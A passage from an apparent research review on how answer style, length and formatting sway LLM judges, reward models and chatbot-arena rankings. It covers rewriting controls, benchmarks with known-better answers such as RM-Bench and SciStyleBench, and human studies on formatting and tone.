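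The three studies therefore agree that style isn't the whole explanation, but they disagree on whether equalizing it helps. The control supports Mahbub and Feng's view that judges stick to what they believe. It also suggests that much of this behaviour isn't self-preference, because judges choose other models' wrong answers almost as often as their own. The results were similar when Roytburg and colleagues used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge.

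The same control could clarify the paraphrasing result. If paraphrasing the correct answer also made judges more likely to choose a third model's wrong answer, it probably made the correct answer less convincing. If this happened only when the wrong answer was the judge's own, self-preference would be the better explanation.

### Polishing answers and tidying students' work

Rewriting can also test how stable a judge's verdicts are. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 2,092 pairs, each with one correct answer and one containing a planted error, such as a made-up fact or a missing condition. GPT-4o then rewrote the answers in a more formal style, keeping their length within 20% of the original. Seven models judged each pair in both its original and rewritten versions.

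Polishing both answers into one style left the verdict unchanged on 90.6% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 98.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the other judges in between. Padding only the wrong answer to about twice its length had a much larger effect on some judges. GPT-4o-mini kept its verdict on just 58.6% of pairs, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on 94.1%. Padding and polishing are different changes, so the gap isn't purely due to changing one answer instead of both.

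GPT-4o had created each wrong answer by planting a single error, so the two answers in a pair were often already alike in style. Polishing them therefore removed little difference in style, yet it still changed between 2% and 9% of verdicts. An analyst who rewrites answers into a common style should expect some verdicts to switch even when the styles were already similar.

Li and colleagues also warn against rewriting answers after people have voted on them. The votes apply to the original texts, and someone who preferred an answer for its clear layout might not prefer the rewritten version. The researchers therefore rewrite existing pairs only when the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's preference. An arena using common-style rewriting would have to show the rewritten answers to new voters. Mahbub and Feng, Chen and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all used judge models to choose between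 rewritten answers, so their results don't show how people would vote.

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used rewriting to find out why language models grade students' mathematics badly. The researchers compared models' marks with expert graders' marks on 224 high school exam answers. Students' work is often messy, which might confuse a model, so the researchers took 72 answers on which a model's mark was at least two points off and had them rewritten in a standard format that kept the student's reasoning.

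After the rewriting, 64 of the 72 marks (88.9%) were still at least two points off, and only two matched the expert's exactly. Messy presentation therefore doesn't seem to be the main cause of the errors. Some of the eight improvements may not be due to the rewriting, because the researchers selected the model's worst marks, and a second attempt would probably have improved a few of them anyway.

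This test has a problem similar to the one with old votes, because the expert marked the student's original work. If the rewriting filled a gap in the student's reasoning, a higher mark for the new version could be correct but would still count as a failure. The test also scored answers one at a time, and a judge that isn't distracted by style when marking a single answer might still use it to choose between two similar ones.

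### How rewriting changes meaning

The main objection to common-style rewriting is that language models don't reliably keep the meaning of a text, even when the task gives no reason to change it. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often rewriting changes the certainty of a claim. In one example, a radiology report gave chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, and a paraphrase by Qwen3 8B presented the disease as the cause.

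Five language models paraphrased single sentences, and another model compared how certain each sentence and its paraphrase were. Depending on the model, paraphrasing changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64.0% of scientific findings and 24.3% to 38.3% of radiology sentences. Larger models weren't consistently better at preserving certainty. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the certainty of 29.1% of the radiology sentences, and the much larger Claude Opus 4.7 changed 27.4%.

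Most of the models raised certainty about 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Four of the five models raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the most cautious scientific findings, but lowered the certainty of only 20% to 50% of the most confident ones.

This is a serious problem when two models differ in caution. Suppose B in the earlier example tends to write "may cause" where A writes "causes", and B's caution is justified. Rewriting changes many of B's claims from "may cause" to "causes". If the judge rewards confidence, B wins more often, and part of A's 12-point drop comes from changes to B's claims. If the judge rewards accuracy, B loses credit for the caution that made its original claims accurate.

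Better instructions help only a little. With a simple prompt, paraphrases changed the certainty of 50.6% of scientific findings, averaged over the five models. When Belem and colleagues told the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the certainty, the rate was still 40.1%. Increases and decreases in certainty had become about equally common, but even with that overall balance, a rewriter could still make a cautious model's claims stronger and a confident model's claims weaker.

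Rewriting an answer again to match the other's style more closely can further distort how certain its claims sound. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five successive paraphrases.

Rewriting changes style as well as certainty. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had three language models rewrite 300 personal stories and measured 13 features of style, such as word length, punctuation and the use of "I". All three models shifted each feature in the same direction. Contractions fell by 31%, commas rose by 67%, and the share of stories with at least one dash went from 26% to 72%. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average shift by 32%.

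For common-style rewriting, this convergence is partly good news, because the purpose is to make texts sound alike. But the models that did so most thoroughly also changed the meaning more:

| Rewriting model | Average shift in style (standard deviations) | Rewrites matched to their originals by style | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 14.3% | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 1.7% | 0.85 |
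| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 1.0% | 0.84 |

Chance alone would produce a matching rate of 0.3%, so Claude and Gemini removed nearly all the traces of the original style that this test could detect. The pattern suggests a trade-off between removing style and preserving meaning, but three models are too few to establish a rule.

The rewrites also contained fewer words such as "because" and "therefore", and more abstract nouns such as "realization". In an explanation, those connecting words often show how one claim supports another, so removing them could make a good answer worse. However, personal stories are much less formal than most chatbot answers, so a rewriter might change chatbot answers less.

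### Checking the rewrites

The similarity scores in the table compare embeddings of the texts. Unrelated texts scored about 0.22, so scores of 0.84 to 0.90 show that the rewrites were still about the same events. The scores stayed high even though the narrators' reasoning and point of view had shifted. Chen and colleagues relied on a similar check when they plotted the embeddings of original and rewritten answers and found that the two sets overlapped. This check would probably reveal a change of subject, but it could easily miss a change from "may" to "is".

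Comparing the texts claim by claim is more sensitive. For longer texts, Belem and colleagues had a model match each claim to its counterpart in the rewritten version and compare their certainty. In scientific abstracts, 15.0% to 24.8% of the matched claims had changed in certainty. A check on chatbot answers would also have to count claims that the rewriter dropped or added, since those have no counterpart.

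The comparison itself can be wrong. Belem and colleagues tested their method against human judgments for single sentences, but not for whole documents. Even for sentences, people often disagreed about which version sounded more certain. The comparing model's judgments correlated at 0.47 with the average human judgment, compared with only 0.34 for a typical individual's. The model is therefore a reasonable substitute for one careful reader, but not a definitive source of correct answers.

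People can also judge whether a rewritten answer is as good as the original. Mahbub and Feng recruited 30 people to compare 500 answers before and after the synonym replacement, without telling them which was which. Five people judged each pair, and the 2,500 judgments showed no detectable difference in quality. With that many judgments, they would probably have detected even a 53–47 preference. But individual answers could have become better or worse without changing the average, and replacing two words is a much smaller change than rewriting a whole answer.

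A third-party judge, one that wrote neither answer, can also help check whether rewriting damaged an answer's quality. Mahbub and Feng showed the same altered answers to such judges. These judges changed their verdicts much less than judges whose own answer had been altered, so most of the effect of the synonyms didn't come from damage to quality. The same test would be useful for full paraphrases, though it can miss subtle damage, such as a changed qualifier in a broad rewrite.

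A comparison of two models should report the results of these checks separately for each model. If the rewriter alters 10% of model A's claims and 25% of model B's, an overall rate of 17.5% hides the imbalance that could distort the ranking.

Code allows a stricter check because researchers can run it. When Mahbub and Feng had a model restyle programs, they ran both versions on the tests supplied with each problem and discarded the 2% whose output had changed. For one judge, Llama 3.3 70B, restyling raised the share of correct verdicts in comparisons with GPT-4o from 39% to 50% on problems where the judge's own program was wrong. The tests cover only some inputs, but they check whether a rewrite still does the same job much more directly than a similarity score does.

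## Tests in which the better answer is known

Running two programs can show which one works without relying on a judge's opinion. Several tests extend this idea to other kinds of answers. Researchers build pairs in which one answer is known to be better, either because an answer key confirms it or because they deliberately added a flaw to the other. They then vary the length, layout or wording of each answer independently and count how often the judge picks the better one.

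People preferred lists in matched pairs, where the content was equal. That may be a matter of taste, but choosing a false answer because it is long is a mistake.

### Wrong answers against short or ungrammatical ones

Wu and Aji ran an early test of this kind in *Style Over Substance* (2023). They had GPT-4 answer each of 40 general questions in 12 ways. Some answers were correct, some had minor or major factual errors, and some were correct but had the spelling or grammatical mistakes of someone learning English. Each type had a version of about 100 words and another of about 50. The researchers checked every answer and edited those that didn't have the intended faults.

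For a question about dealing with stress, the minor errors included advice to sleep for 10 hours. The major errors included advice to drink 10 cups of coffee a day and to practise "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga.

Pairing every type with every other, in both orders, gave 5,280 comparisons. GPT-4, Claude-1 and 377 crowd workers judged the full set, and 20 experts judged a sample of 200. The experts had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, but weren't specialists in the questions' subjects. The table shows the resulting Elo ratings, on the same scale as the arenas' scores. The answers were about 100 words long unless marked as short.

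| Answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct, spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
| Correct, grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

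By these ratings, GPT-4 would choose a long answer with several minor errors over a short correct one about 65% of the time. It would also choose an answer with major errors over a correct but ungrammatical one about 63% of the time, while experts would choose the correct one 78% of the time.

Wu and Aji conclude that judges penalize factual errors less than brevity or bad grammar. That describes the two judge models well, but it describes the experts only when the errors are minor.

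The crowd workers barely distinguished between the answers. They chose an answer with major errors over a correct one of the same length about 41% of the time. They probably weren't reading closely. Their agreement with the experts was 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.51 between GPT-4 and Claude-1.

The results for short answers are harder to interpret than those for grammar. A 50-word answer contains less advice than a 100-word one, and the judge models were instructed to consider the level of detail, so some of their preference for long answers came from following those instructions.

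### Separate ratings for separate qualities

Wu and Aji propose asking about accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, and calculating a rating for each. For example, an explanation of black holes can be accurate but useless to an eight-year-old. With separate ratings, readers can decide which quality matters most.

When judging accuracy alone, GPT-4 gave the short correct answers 1158 points and the long answers with several minor errors 993. At those scores, it would choose the correct answer 72% of the time, up from 35% in the overall comparison. So GPT-4 could detect many of the errors but gave them too little weight in its overall verdicts.

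The separate ratings still affected one another. GPT-4 rated the ungrammatical answers at 1018 for accuracy and the well-written correct ones at 1200, although neither set contained factual errors. The clearer question helped the crowd workers little. They rated short correct answers at 963 for accuracy and short answers with major errors at 955.

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) also asked judge models for separate scores, but in the same response as the overall verdict. They used Arena-Hard, the automatic benchmark from LMSYS, and compared the scores that different chatbots received. On average across four judge models, the correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

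Feuer and colleagues take this as evidence that style dominates the verdict. But a judge may form a general impression first and repeat it when asked about something as vague as style. Asking for everything at once makes this more likely than Wu and Aji's separate questions do.

The researchers' next experiment gives more direct evidence because it altered the answers themselves. They changed an important fact in each of one chatbot's answers. In other versions, they told GPT-4o-mini to make the answers bland, concise or sarcastic without changing the factual claims. The chatbot's score fell by 13% with the wrong facts, 8% with bland wording, 63% with concise answers and 96% with sarcasm. A chatbot that had won 40% of its comparisons would win about 35% with the wrong facts and under 2% with sarcasm.

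These changes aren't on a common scale. The sarcastic version was obnoxious throughout, while the wrong version had only one altered fact in an otherwise sound answer. The judge may have missed that fact. Still, a 13% loss is small if the altered fact was central to the answer.

### Judge models' preferences and measured ability

Feuer and colleagues also asked whether chatbots preferred by judge models do better on tests with answer keys. They combined 19 existing tests into SOS-Bench, which has 152,380 questions on world knowledge, instruction following and safety. The table shows three chatbots before and after DPO, the preference training that had lengthened the Tülu 2 models' answers.

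| Original training data | Arena-Hard | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

The judge's scores rose by half or more in each case, while knowledge fell slightly. The changes in instruction following are within the margin of error, and only the Magpie chatbot became clearly safer. A large gain in a judge model's scores is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot knows more. It could still reflect a real improvement, since a chatbot can learn to organize and explain what it already knows.

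The paper's broader claim, that judge models' preferences don't correlate with these abilities, is too strong. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard correlated at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests with answer keys. With so few models, a correlation of 0.51 is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.9. The benchmark comparisons for Compar:IA were also imprecise because they included few models.

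### RM-Bench: three styles for each answer

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models on about 1,300 prompts in chat, maths, code and safety. GPT-4o wrote nearly all the answers, both right and wrong, so a reward model can't succeed by recognizing the work of a stronger chatbot. For maths and code, GPT-4o answered each prompt several times, and the researchers kept one answer that passed an automatic check and one that failed. For chat, GPT-4o inserted factual errors into its own answers, and people confirmed the errors.

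The original answers were detailed and formatted in markdown. GPT-4o rewrote each one as detailed plain text and then as a short summary. Pairing the three correct versions with the three wrong ones gives a grid of nine comparisons:

| | Wrong: short | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: detailed, markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct: short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
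| **Correct: detailed, markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A comparison is easy if the correct answer has the more elaborate style and hard if the wrong answer does. FsfairX is the reward model whose length preference Reber and colleagues examined. On chat prompts, it chose the correct answer in an average of 93.3% of easy comparisons, 72.1% of normal ones and 18.6% of hard ones.

The Bradley–Terry formula gives a rough idea of how content and style compare in importance. Let $q$ be the advantage of correct content in log odds, and $s$ the advantage of the more elaborate style:

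$$\log\text{ odds} = q + s \;\;(\text{easy}), \qquad q \;\;(\text{normal}), \qquad q - s \;\;(\text{hard})$$

The normal cells give a $q$ of 0.95, and half the difference between the easy and hard cells gives an $s$ of 2.05. Being correct multiplied an answer's odds of winning by about 2.6, while being more elaborate multiplied them by nearly 8. These figures are approximate because the calculation treats all pairs as alike.

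The next table gives accuracy across all four subjects. The last two rows come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduced a newer series of reward models.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| Tülu 2.5 13B, trained on Chatbot Arena data | 87.0% | 54.2% | 15.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
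| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

Guessing would give 50% everywhere. The reward model trained on Chatbot Arena data did little better than that when the styles matched, and its other scores are close to what a preference for elaborate answers alone would produce. SOLAR had the opposite preference and did best when the correct answer was plainer.

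Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best model overall in the original study, scored only 28.4% on hard maths comparisons and 30.7% on hard code comparisons. In these comparisons, extra detail can't make up for the error, because the final result is wrong or the program fails. One objection to the chat comparisons is that the rewriting also changed the content. The short correct answers averaged 40 tokens and the detailed wrong ones 406, and some readers might find a long answer with one error more useful than a single correct sentence.

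RM-Bench also can't separate the effect of formatting from that of length. When GPT-4o removed the markdown from the correct safety answers, their average length fell from 385 tokens to 172, far more than the missing symbols could explain.

### How far newer models have improved

The best model in the table still loses about four percentage points when the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, but the 2024 models often lost 40 or more. Its developers used human reviewers and language models to select 26 million preference pairs from an initial 40 million. They also trained this version on discarded pairs with the verdicts reversed. The model improved in the normal cells as well as the hard ones, so it became better at judging content.

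A higher score on the hard comparisons alone could only mean that a model rewards elaborate answers less. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) retrained a reward model after reweighting its training pairs, aiming for lower accuracy on easy comparisons and higher accuracy on hard ones. Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, but easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. Normal accuracy barely changed, from 70.6% to 69.1%, so style influenced the model less, but it was no better at identifying correct answers. A target that treated each subject separately raised hard accuracy to 52.6%, with a smaller loss on easy comparisons.

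Prompted judge models have improved too. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports an average of 91.5% on RM-Bench with Qwen3.5-27B as the judge, compared with 73.1% for GPT-4o. The best Skywork model still averages higher, at 96.0%. Some newer systems score much lower. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.1% and calls its results state of the art, but its comparison leaves out the Skywork-Reward-V2 series.

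A high score on RM-Bench doesn't rule out other biases, because the test varies only length and markdown. Liu and colleagues themselves found that one reward model strongly preferred code without any explanation, a bias the test doesn't measure. Wang and colleagues cite Fein and colleagues, whose tests included three Skywork-Reward-V2 models and revealed persistent biases involving length, expressions of uncertainty, answer position, sycophancy and the style of particular chatbots.

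### One scientific idea in 15 versions

RM-Bench mostly uses answers that are right or wrong. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, extended the design to research proposals, which have no answer key. Their test, SciStyleBench, takes 600 ideas from papers at two machine-learning conferences and has DeepSeek-V3 produce 15 versions of each:

- three for reference: the original, a paraphrase and a plain version;
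- five that change only the presentation, by making the idea wordier, grander or more confident, or by stressing its novelty or its applications;
- three that change the content, by removing its support, adding a logical flaw or adding useful substance;
- four that combine changes, such as a flawed idea presented with great confidence.

Nobody needs to know how good the original idea is, because the test depends only on which version is better. Judge models score each version separately for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. Ji and colleagues measure the effect of style by comparing a restyled version with the paraphrase. Their formula also subtracts the plain version's score from both, but those terms cancel, leaving

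$$\text{Style Bias Index} = \text{average of } |J(\text{restyled}) - J(\text{paraphrase})|$$

where $J$ is the judge's score. They also count how often better content scores higher, and how often a strong idea in plain language beats a weak one with persuasive packaging. The table averages these measures over four general-purpose judges, each tested without background literature and with two kinds of it.

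| Method | Style Bias Index | Better content scores higher | Plain strong idea beats packaged weak one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring | 0.566 | 50.4% | 55.4% |
| Judge told to consider style | 0.581 | 55.1% | 57.1% |
| Style notes from a strong language model | 0.999 | 56.0% | 85.3% |
| Style notes from a trained model | 0.501 | 75.9% | 89.9% |

Because ties count as failures, the 50.4% doesn't mean that the judges were guessing. A judge that gave every version the same score would have an ideal Style Bias Index of 0 but would never recognize better content. OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, came close to this in one setting, with an index of 0.078 and 0% on both other measures.

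The averages also combine very different results from individual judges. With direct scoring, Qwen3.5-4B preferred the plain strong idea in 85 to 94% of comparisons, depending on the background literature, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in only 1 to 25%.

The Style Bias Index probably overstates the bias. It counts random variation in scores as bias. Clarity was the most affected score, and a wordy rewrite can be less clear, so marking it down isn't necessarily a mistake. Human reviewers found that about 9% of the sampled rewrites changed the perceived quality of the idea. But style could still affect which ideas a laboratory pursues. When Ji and colleagues ranked the 600 ideas, restyling changed 15.9% of the places in the top 30.

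As a remedy, they propose SciStyleExtractor, a small language model that reads each idea and writes a note for the judge. The note gives the style, an estimate of how far it is from neutral, and instructions on what to disregard. Unlike common-style rewriting, this method leaves the idea's text unchanged, so it can't drop a qualifier.

The notes helped the judges recognize better content much more than they reduced the effect of style. The average index fell by only 11%, and for Qwen3.5-27B, the judge initially least affected by style, it rose from about 0.28 to 0.51. If the extractor learned from rewrites produced the same way as the test versions, it may also be recognizing patterns in DeepSeek-V3's writing, which would make it less useful for proposals written by people.

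### Does comparing two answers make the problem worse?

Reward models and the judges in SciStyleBench usually score texts one at a time, and style still affects their scores. Direct comparison therefore can't be the only cause, but it might make the problem worse. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) argue that it does, because putting two answers side by side draws attention to superficial differences.

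The same judge models were tested on both difficult and ordinary pairs. The difficult pairs came from LLMBar, a test in which one answer follows the instructions and the other looks good but doesn't follow them. The ordinary pairs came from MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot answers with human verdicts. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human choice.

| Judge | Difficult: scored singly | Difficult: compared | Ordinary: scored singly | Ordinary: compared |
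|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

Scoring each answer separately worked better than comparing the two on the difficult pairs, but worse on the ordinary ones. On the difficult pairs, comparison did worse by 16 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo and by 2 with GPT-4o. With 319 pairs, two points is only six verdicts, so these results give little reason to expect a large effect in stronger models.

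The advantage of comparison on ordinary pairs may be partly due to the scoring method. For MT-Bench, the researchers used the judges' scores as they were, so two answers could easily tie. For LLMBar, they averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it, which produces finer distinctions and makes ties less likely.

The judges often noticed the worse answer's weaknesses and chose it anyway. Jeong and colleagues read the explanations for 100 wrong verdicts and found that 64 correctly described the weaknesses of the answer the judge preferred. Wu and Aji similarly found that GPT-4 could detect errors, but that these had little effect on its overall verdict.

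Jeong and colleagues therefore had the judge write notes on each answer separately before comparing them. On difficult pairs, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 68.0% to 78.1%, the same as with single scoring. But on ordinary pairs, its accuracy fell from 67.2% to 64.1%, so some of the benefit of comparison was lost.

*RightDiff* has its judge list the differences between two answers and label each as material or immaterial. Length and decorative formatting are immaterial unless the user asked for them. The judge then writes criteria based only on the material differences and applies them to both answers. With 8 billion parameters, it scored 73.1% on RM-Bench's chat prompts, compared with 67.2% for GPT-4o. This result shows that a judge can compare answers directly without being unusually vulnerable to style. However, Chen and colleagues also trained the judge specifically for this procedure,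 so the result doesn't show how much the procedure contributed.

### Questions that can't be checked

These tests need a difference in quality that researchers can verify, which excludes much of what people ask chatbots. Wu and Aji left out writing and role-play questions because people would disagree about the answers. Liu and colleagues started their chat section with the 805 prompts from AlpacaEval and removed 286 that had nothing to do with facts. They also discarded prompts whose answers failed their checks, which left fewer than a quarter of the original prompts.

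Planting a fault, as Ji and colleagues did, extends the method to tasks without an answer key. A researcher could put the wrong name in the more elegant of two condolence letters and see whether a judge still prefers it. That would show whether the judge notices the wrong name, but not whether it can tell which of two letters without such errors would be more comforting.

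## Whether presentation should be removed at all

Wording is most of what the reader of a condolence letter cares about, so holding it constant would leave little to compare, but wording hardly matters in the answer to a sum. Most chatbot requests fall somewhere in between, and people who run and study arenas disagree about how to rank models on them. Some would use the votes as they are, some would adjust them for presentation, and some would publish both rankings.

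### The case for each ranking

The argument for raw votes is that people have to read an answer before they can use it. A clear answer saves time and is harder to misread, so voters who choose it are choosing something they need. An analyst who removes the effect of length and formatting replaces the voters' idea of a good answer with the analyst's.

Anastasios Angelopoulos, one of the developers of style control, came close to this view in a 2024 Latent Space interview, *In the Arena*. He agreed that voters are biased in various ways, but said "it's not clear whether that's good or bad". Style control was optional at the time, and he worried that making it the default would mean "introducing your opinion". Someone in the conversation replied that having no opinion is an opinion too. That's a fair point, since an arena has to choose which ranking to show first. The arena later changed its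 default.

The argument for adjusting votes is that presentation is easy to imitate. Making a model more knowledgeable is hard, but a developer can make it wordier or more likely to use lists with a small amount of training data. Once every developer does this, the raw ranking partly measures who has done it most. Dubois and colleagues corrected AlpacaEval for this reason. One of the Latent Space interviewers had expected style control to become the default because it seemed "the most obvious thing to control for".

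*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) found that telling a model to answer as an expert made its answers seem deeper, but also longer, less clear and less direct. In some settings, the instruction added terminology without a matching increase in information.

Some presentation is hard to do well. A model can learn from a few examples to use more bold type, but to bold the right phrase it has to identify the most important point. Style control counts bold phrases, so it treats careful emphasis and decoration alike.

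Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings. The argument for this is that the two measure different things. Angelopoulos similarly said that some people want to compare models at equal length and others don't care. One drawback is that developers can advertise whichever ranking is more flattering. The adjusted ranking also depends on which features are included, so Zilinskas and colleagues want arenas to specify their adjusted ranking in advance.

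### How an adjustment can remove too much

Suppose three models answer practical questions, such as how to contest a parking fine. The content of A's and B's answers is far better than that of C's. A's answers are also well organized, with the deadline at the top and the steps in order. The table shows how much content and organization contribute to each model's strength, in log odds relative to C, and the resulting scores on the arenas' scale.

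| Model | Content | Organization | Raw score | Score with organization held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 139 | 87 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | 104 | 104 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A leads the raw ranking, and B leads the adjusted one. If the way A organizes its answers helps people meet the deadline and send the right documents, the adjustment has removed part of what made A the better model, which is over-adjustment. If it only makes A's answers look careful, the adjustment has corrected a mistake in the raw ranking.

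Both could be partly true. If half of the organization advantage is real help, A's score should be 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65, or 113 points, which still puts it ahead of B. A belongs in first place whenever more than a third of that advantage is real. But the votes would be the same whether the share was zero or 100%, so no regression on them can estimate it.

In the French data, Zilinskas and colleagues found a correlation of −0.98 between how much a model formats on average and the change in its rating after formatting control. Heavy formatters lose points almost in proportion to their formatting, whether or not it helps anyone. After the adjustment, models that format more still tended to have higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.46, perhaps because they are better models or have other attractive habits that the regression didn't measure.

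### What research on learning materials suggests

To find out how much of the advantage is real, researchers have to measure what readers get out of a text, as educational psychologists have done for decades. These psychologists use the term "signalling" for cues such as headings, bold type and arrows, which point readers to important material without adding to it.

A 2018 meta-analysis by Schneider, Beege, Nebel and Rey combined 103 studies with 12,201 participants. According to Clearing House Unterricht's *Gestaltung von Lernmaterial* (2018), a German review of that work for teachers, signals improved recall by 0.53 standard deviations, so about 70% of the people who had signals remembered more than the average person without them. Signals also improved transfer, the ability to apply the material to new problems, by 0.33 standard deviations. People who had signals reported slightly less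 mental effort, although they spent longer on the material.

Headings and bold type, the cues most like a chatbot's formatting, improved recall by 0.71 standard deviations and transfer by 0.35. The transfer figure comes from only nine comparisons.

One of the experiments gave 74 pupils aged 14 and 15 a computer lesson on electrical circuits. Half saw voltage in blue and current in red, while the other half saw everything in black and white. The pupils who had seen colours did better on the final test, even though it was on paper and in black and white for everyone.

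Other reviews mostly agree that signals help. *Multimedia Design for Learning*, an overview of 29 reviews, lists signalling among the design principles with the largest benefits. *A meta-analysis of signaling principle in multimedia learning environments* (2020) notes that some studies found no improvement.

This is good evidence that formatting can be valuable, so an analyst shouldn't assume that votes for it are mistakes. It is much weaker evidence about chatbots. Most of the participants were university students in laboratories, and only a handful of comparisons involved other adults. Signals had no detectable effect in mathematics, a common subject on arenas. The people who added the signals also knew which material was correct and important, whereas a chatbot adds its own emphasis. If it puts a wrong date in bold, readers may remember the wrong date better.

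The research also doesn't explain why bold type seemed to matter less in Compar:IA's longer conversations. If cues mainly help people who have little other information, they should help beginners most, but the meta-analysis found no clear difference between people with more and less prior knowledge. Zilinskas and colleagues acknowledge that prior knowledge differs from having read more of a conversation.

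### Experiments with AI answers

A few experiments have tested how the presentation of AI answers affects people's performance. *HoT* (2025) has a model highlight the facts in a question and the parts of its answer that rely on them. It tested 120 such answers, half of them wrong, both with the highlights and with them removed. Each of 63 students judged whether ten answers were correct, and saw either only highlighted answers or only plain ones. The students who saw highlights were faster, but speed is useful only if people still catch the errors, and highlights might make a wrong answer look better supported.

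*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied answer length. Its 24 participants judged whether ChatGPT's answers to 15 reasoning questions were correct. Seven of the answers had an error planted in the conclusion.

| ChatGPT's answer | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 25% judged correctly | 54% | 31% |
| Correct | 72% judged correctly | 81% | 80% |

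These figures are weak evidence that medium-length answers help people notice mistakes. Seven wrong answers were divided among three lengths, leaving only two or three questions per group, so the medium group may have had errors that were easier to notice. The 95% intervals for the wrong answers also overlap, at 13–42%, 36–71% and 17–49%. "Long" is relative too, since the longest answer had 150 words. Friedman and colleagues recommend a follow-up that varies the length while keeping the information the same.

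In the best experiment on tone, *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) asked 470 people to find an embassy on a city map within eight minutes. About a third had help from a friendly chatbot and another third from a direct one, and both chatbots gave the same route. The rest had only written instructions.

With the friendly chatbot, 76% of people found the embassy, compared with 62% with the direct one. The 95% interval for the difference is 4 to 24 percentage points. People were also more satisfied with the friendly chatbot, rating it 101.9 compared with 95.9 for the direct one, on a scale from 19 to 133. People given a plain list of written steps had a higher success rate on this task than those using either chatbot.

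Besides sounding warm, the friendly chatbot wrote more, repeated instructions when people seemed confused and sometimes mentioned nearby landmarks. Any of these additions could have helped people find the embassy, so the experiment shows that a supportive way of giving directions helps, but not that warmth alone does.

The people who benefited may not have noticed, since people's ratings of the two chatbots didn't differ significantly in how helpful or natural they found them, or in how much they would have preferred to ask a human. People who found the embassy weren't detectably more satisfied than people who didn't. Frequent chatbot users were more satisfied than others, but less likely to succeed. Friedman and colleagues cite a similar result from a note-taking experiment, in which people preferred a lot of AI assistance but did better on tests with a moderate amount.

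These results weaken the case for raw votes. Presentation can help people, as supporters of raw votes argue, but preferences don't reliably reflect how much it has helped. Adjusting the votes doesn't fix this, because the adjusted score is still calculated from preferences.

### Readers and tasks differ

The value of presentation may also depend on the reader. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) calculated separate rankings for 115 Chatbot Arena users who had each cast at least 25 votes. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall one was 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry model and 0.43 with Elo ratings. They conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most individuals.

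The data don't support such a strong conclusion. There were 20 models, so someone with 25 votes saw each model two or three times on average. With so few votes, two people with identical tastes could easily get very different rankings. The gap between 0.04 and 0.43 also suggests noise, because both figures come from the same votes. A model that wins all of its few comparisons can get an extremely high Bradley–Terry strength, whereas a win adds at most 32 points to an Elo rating in this study.

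Random samples of the same size, drawn from everybody's votes, would give a fairer baseline. If rankings from those samples matched the overall ranking much better than the individual rankings did, that would mean users' tastes or needs really differ. Some variation is likely anyway, since people comparing equally accurate answers seem to disagree about emoji and tables.

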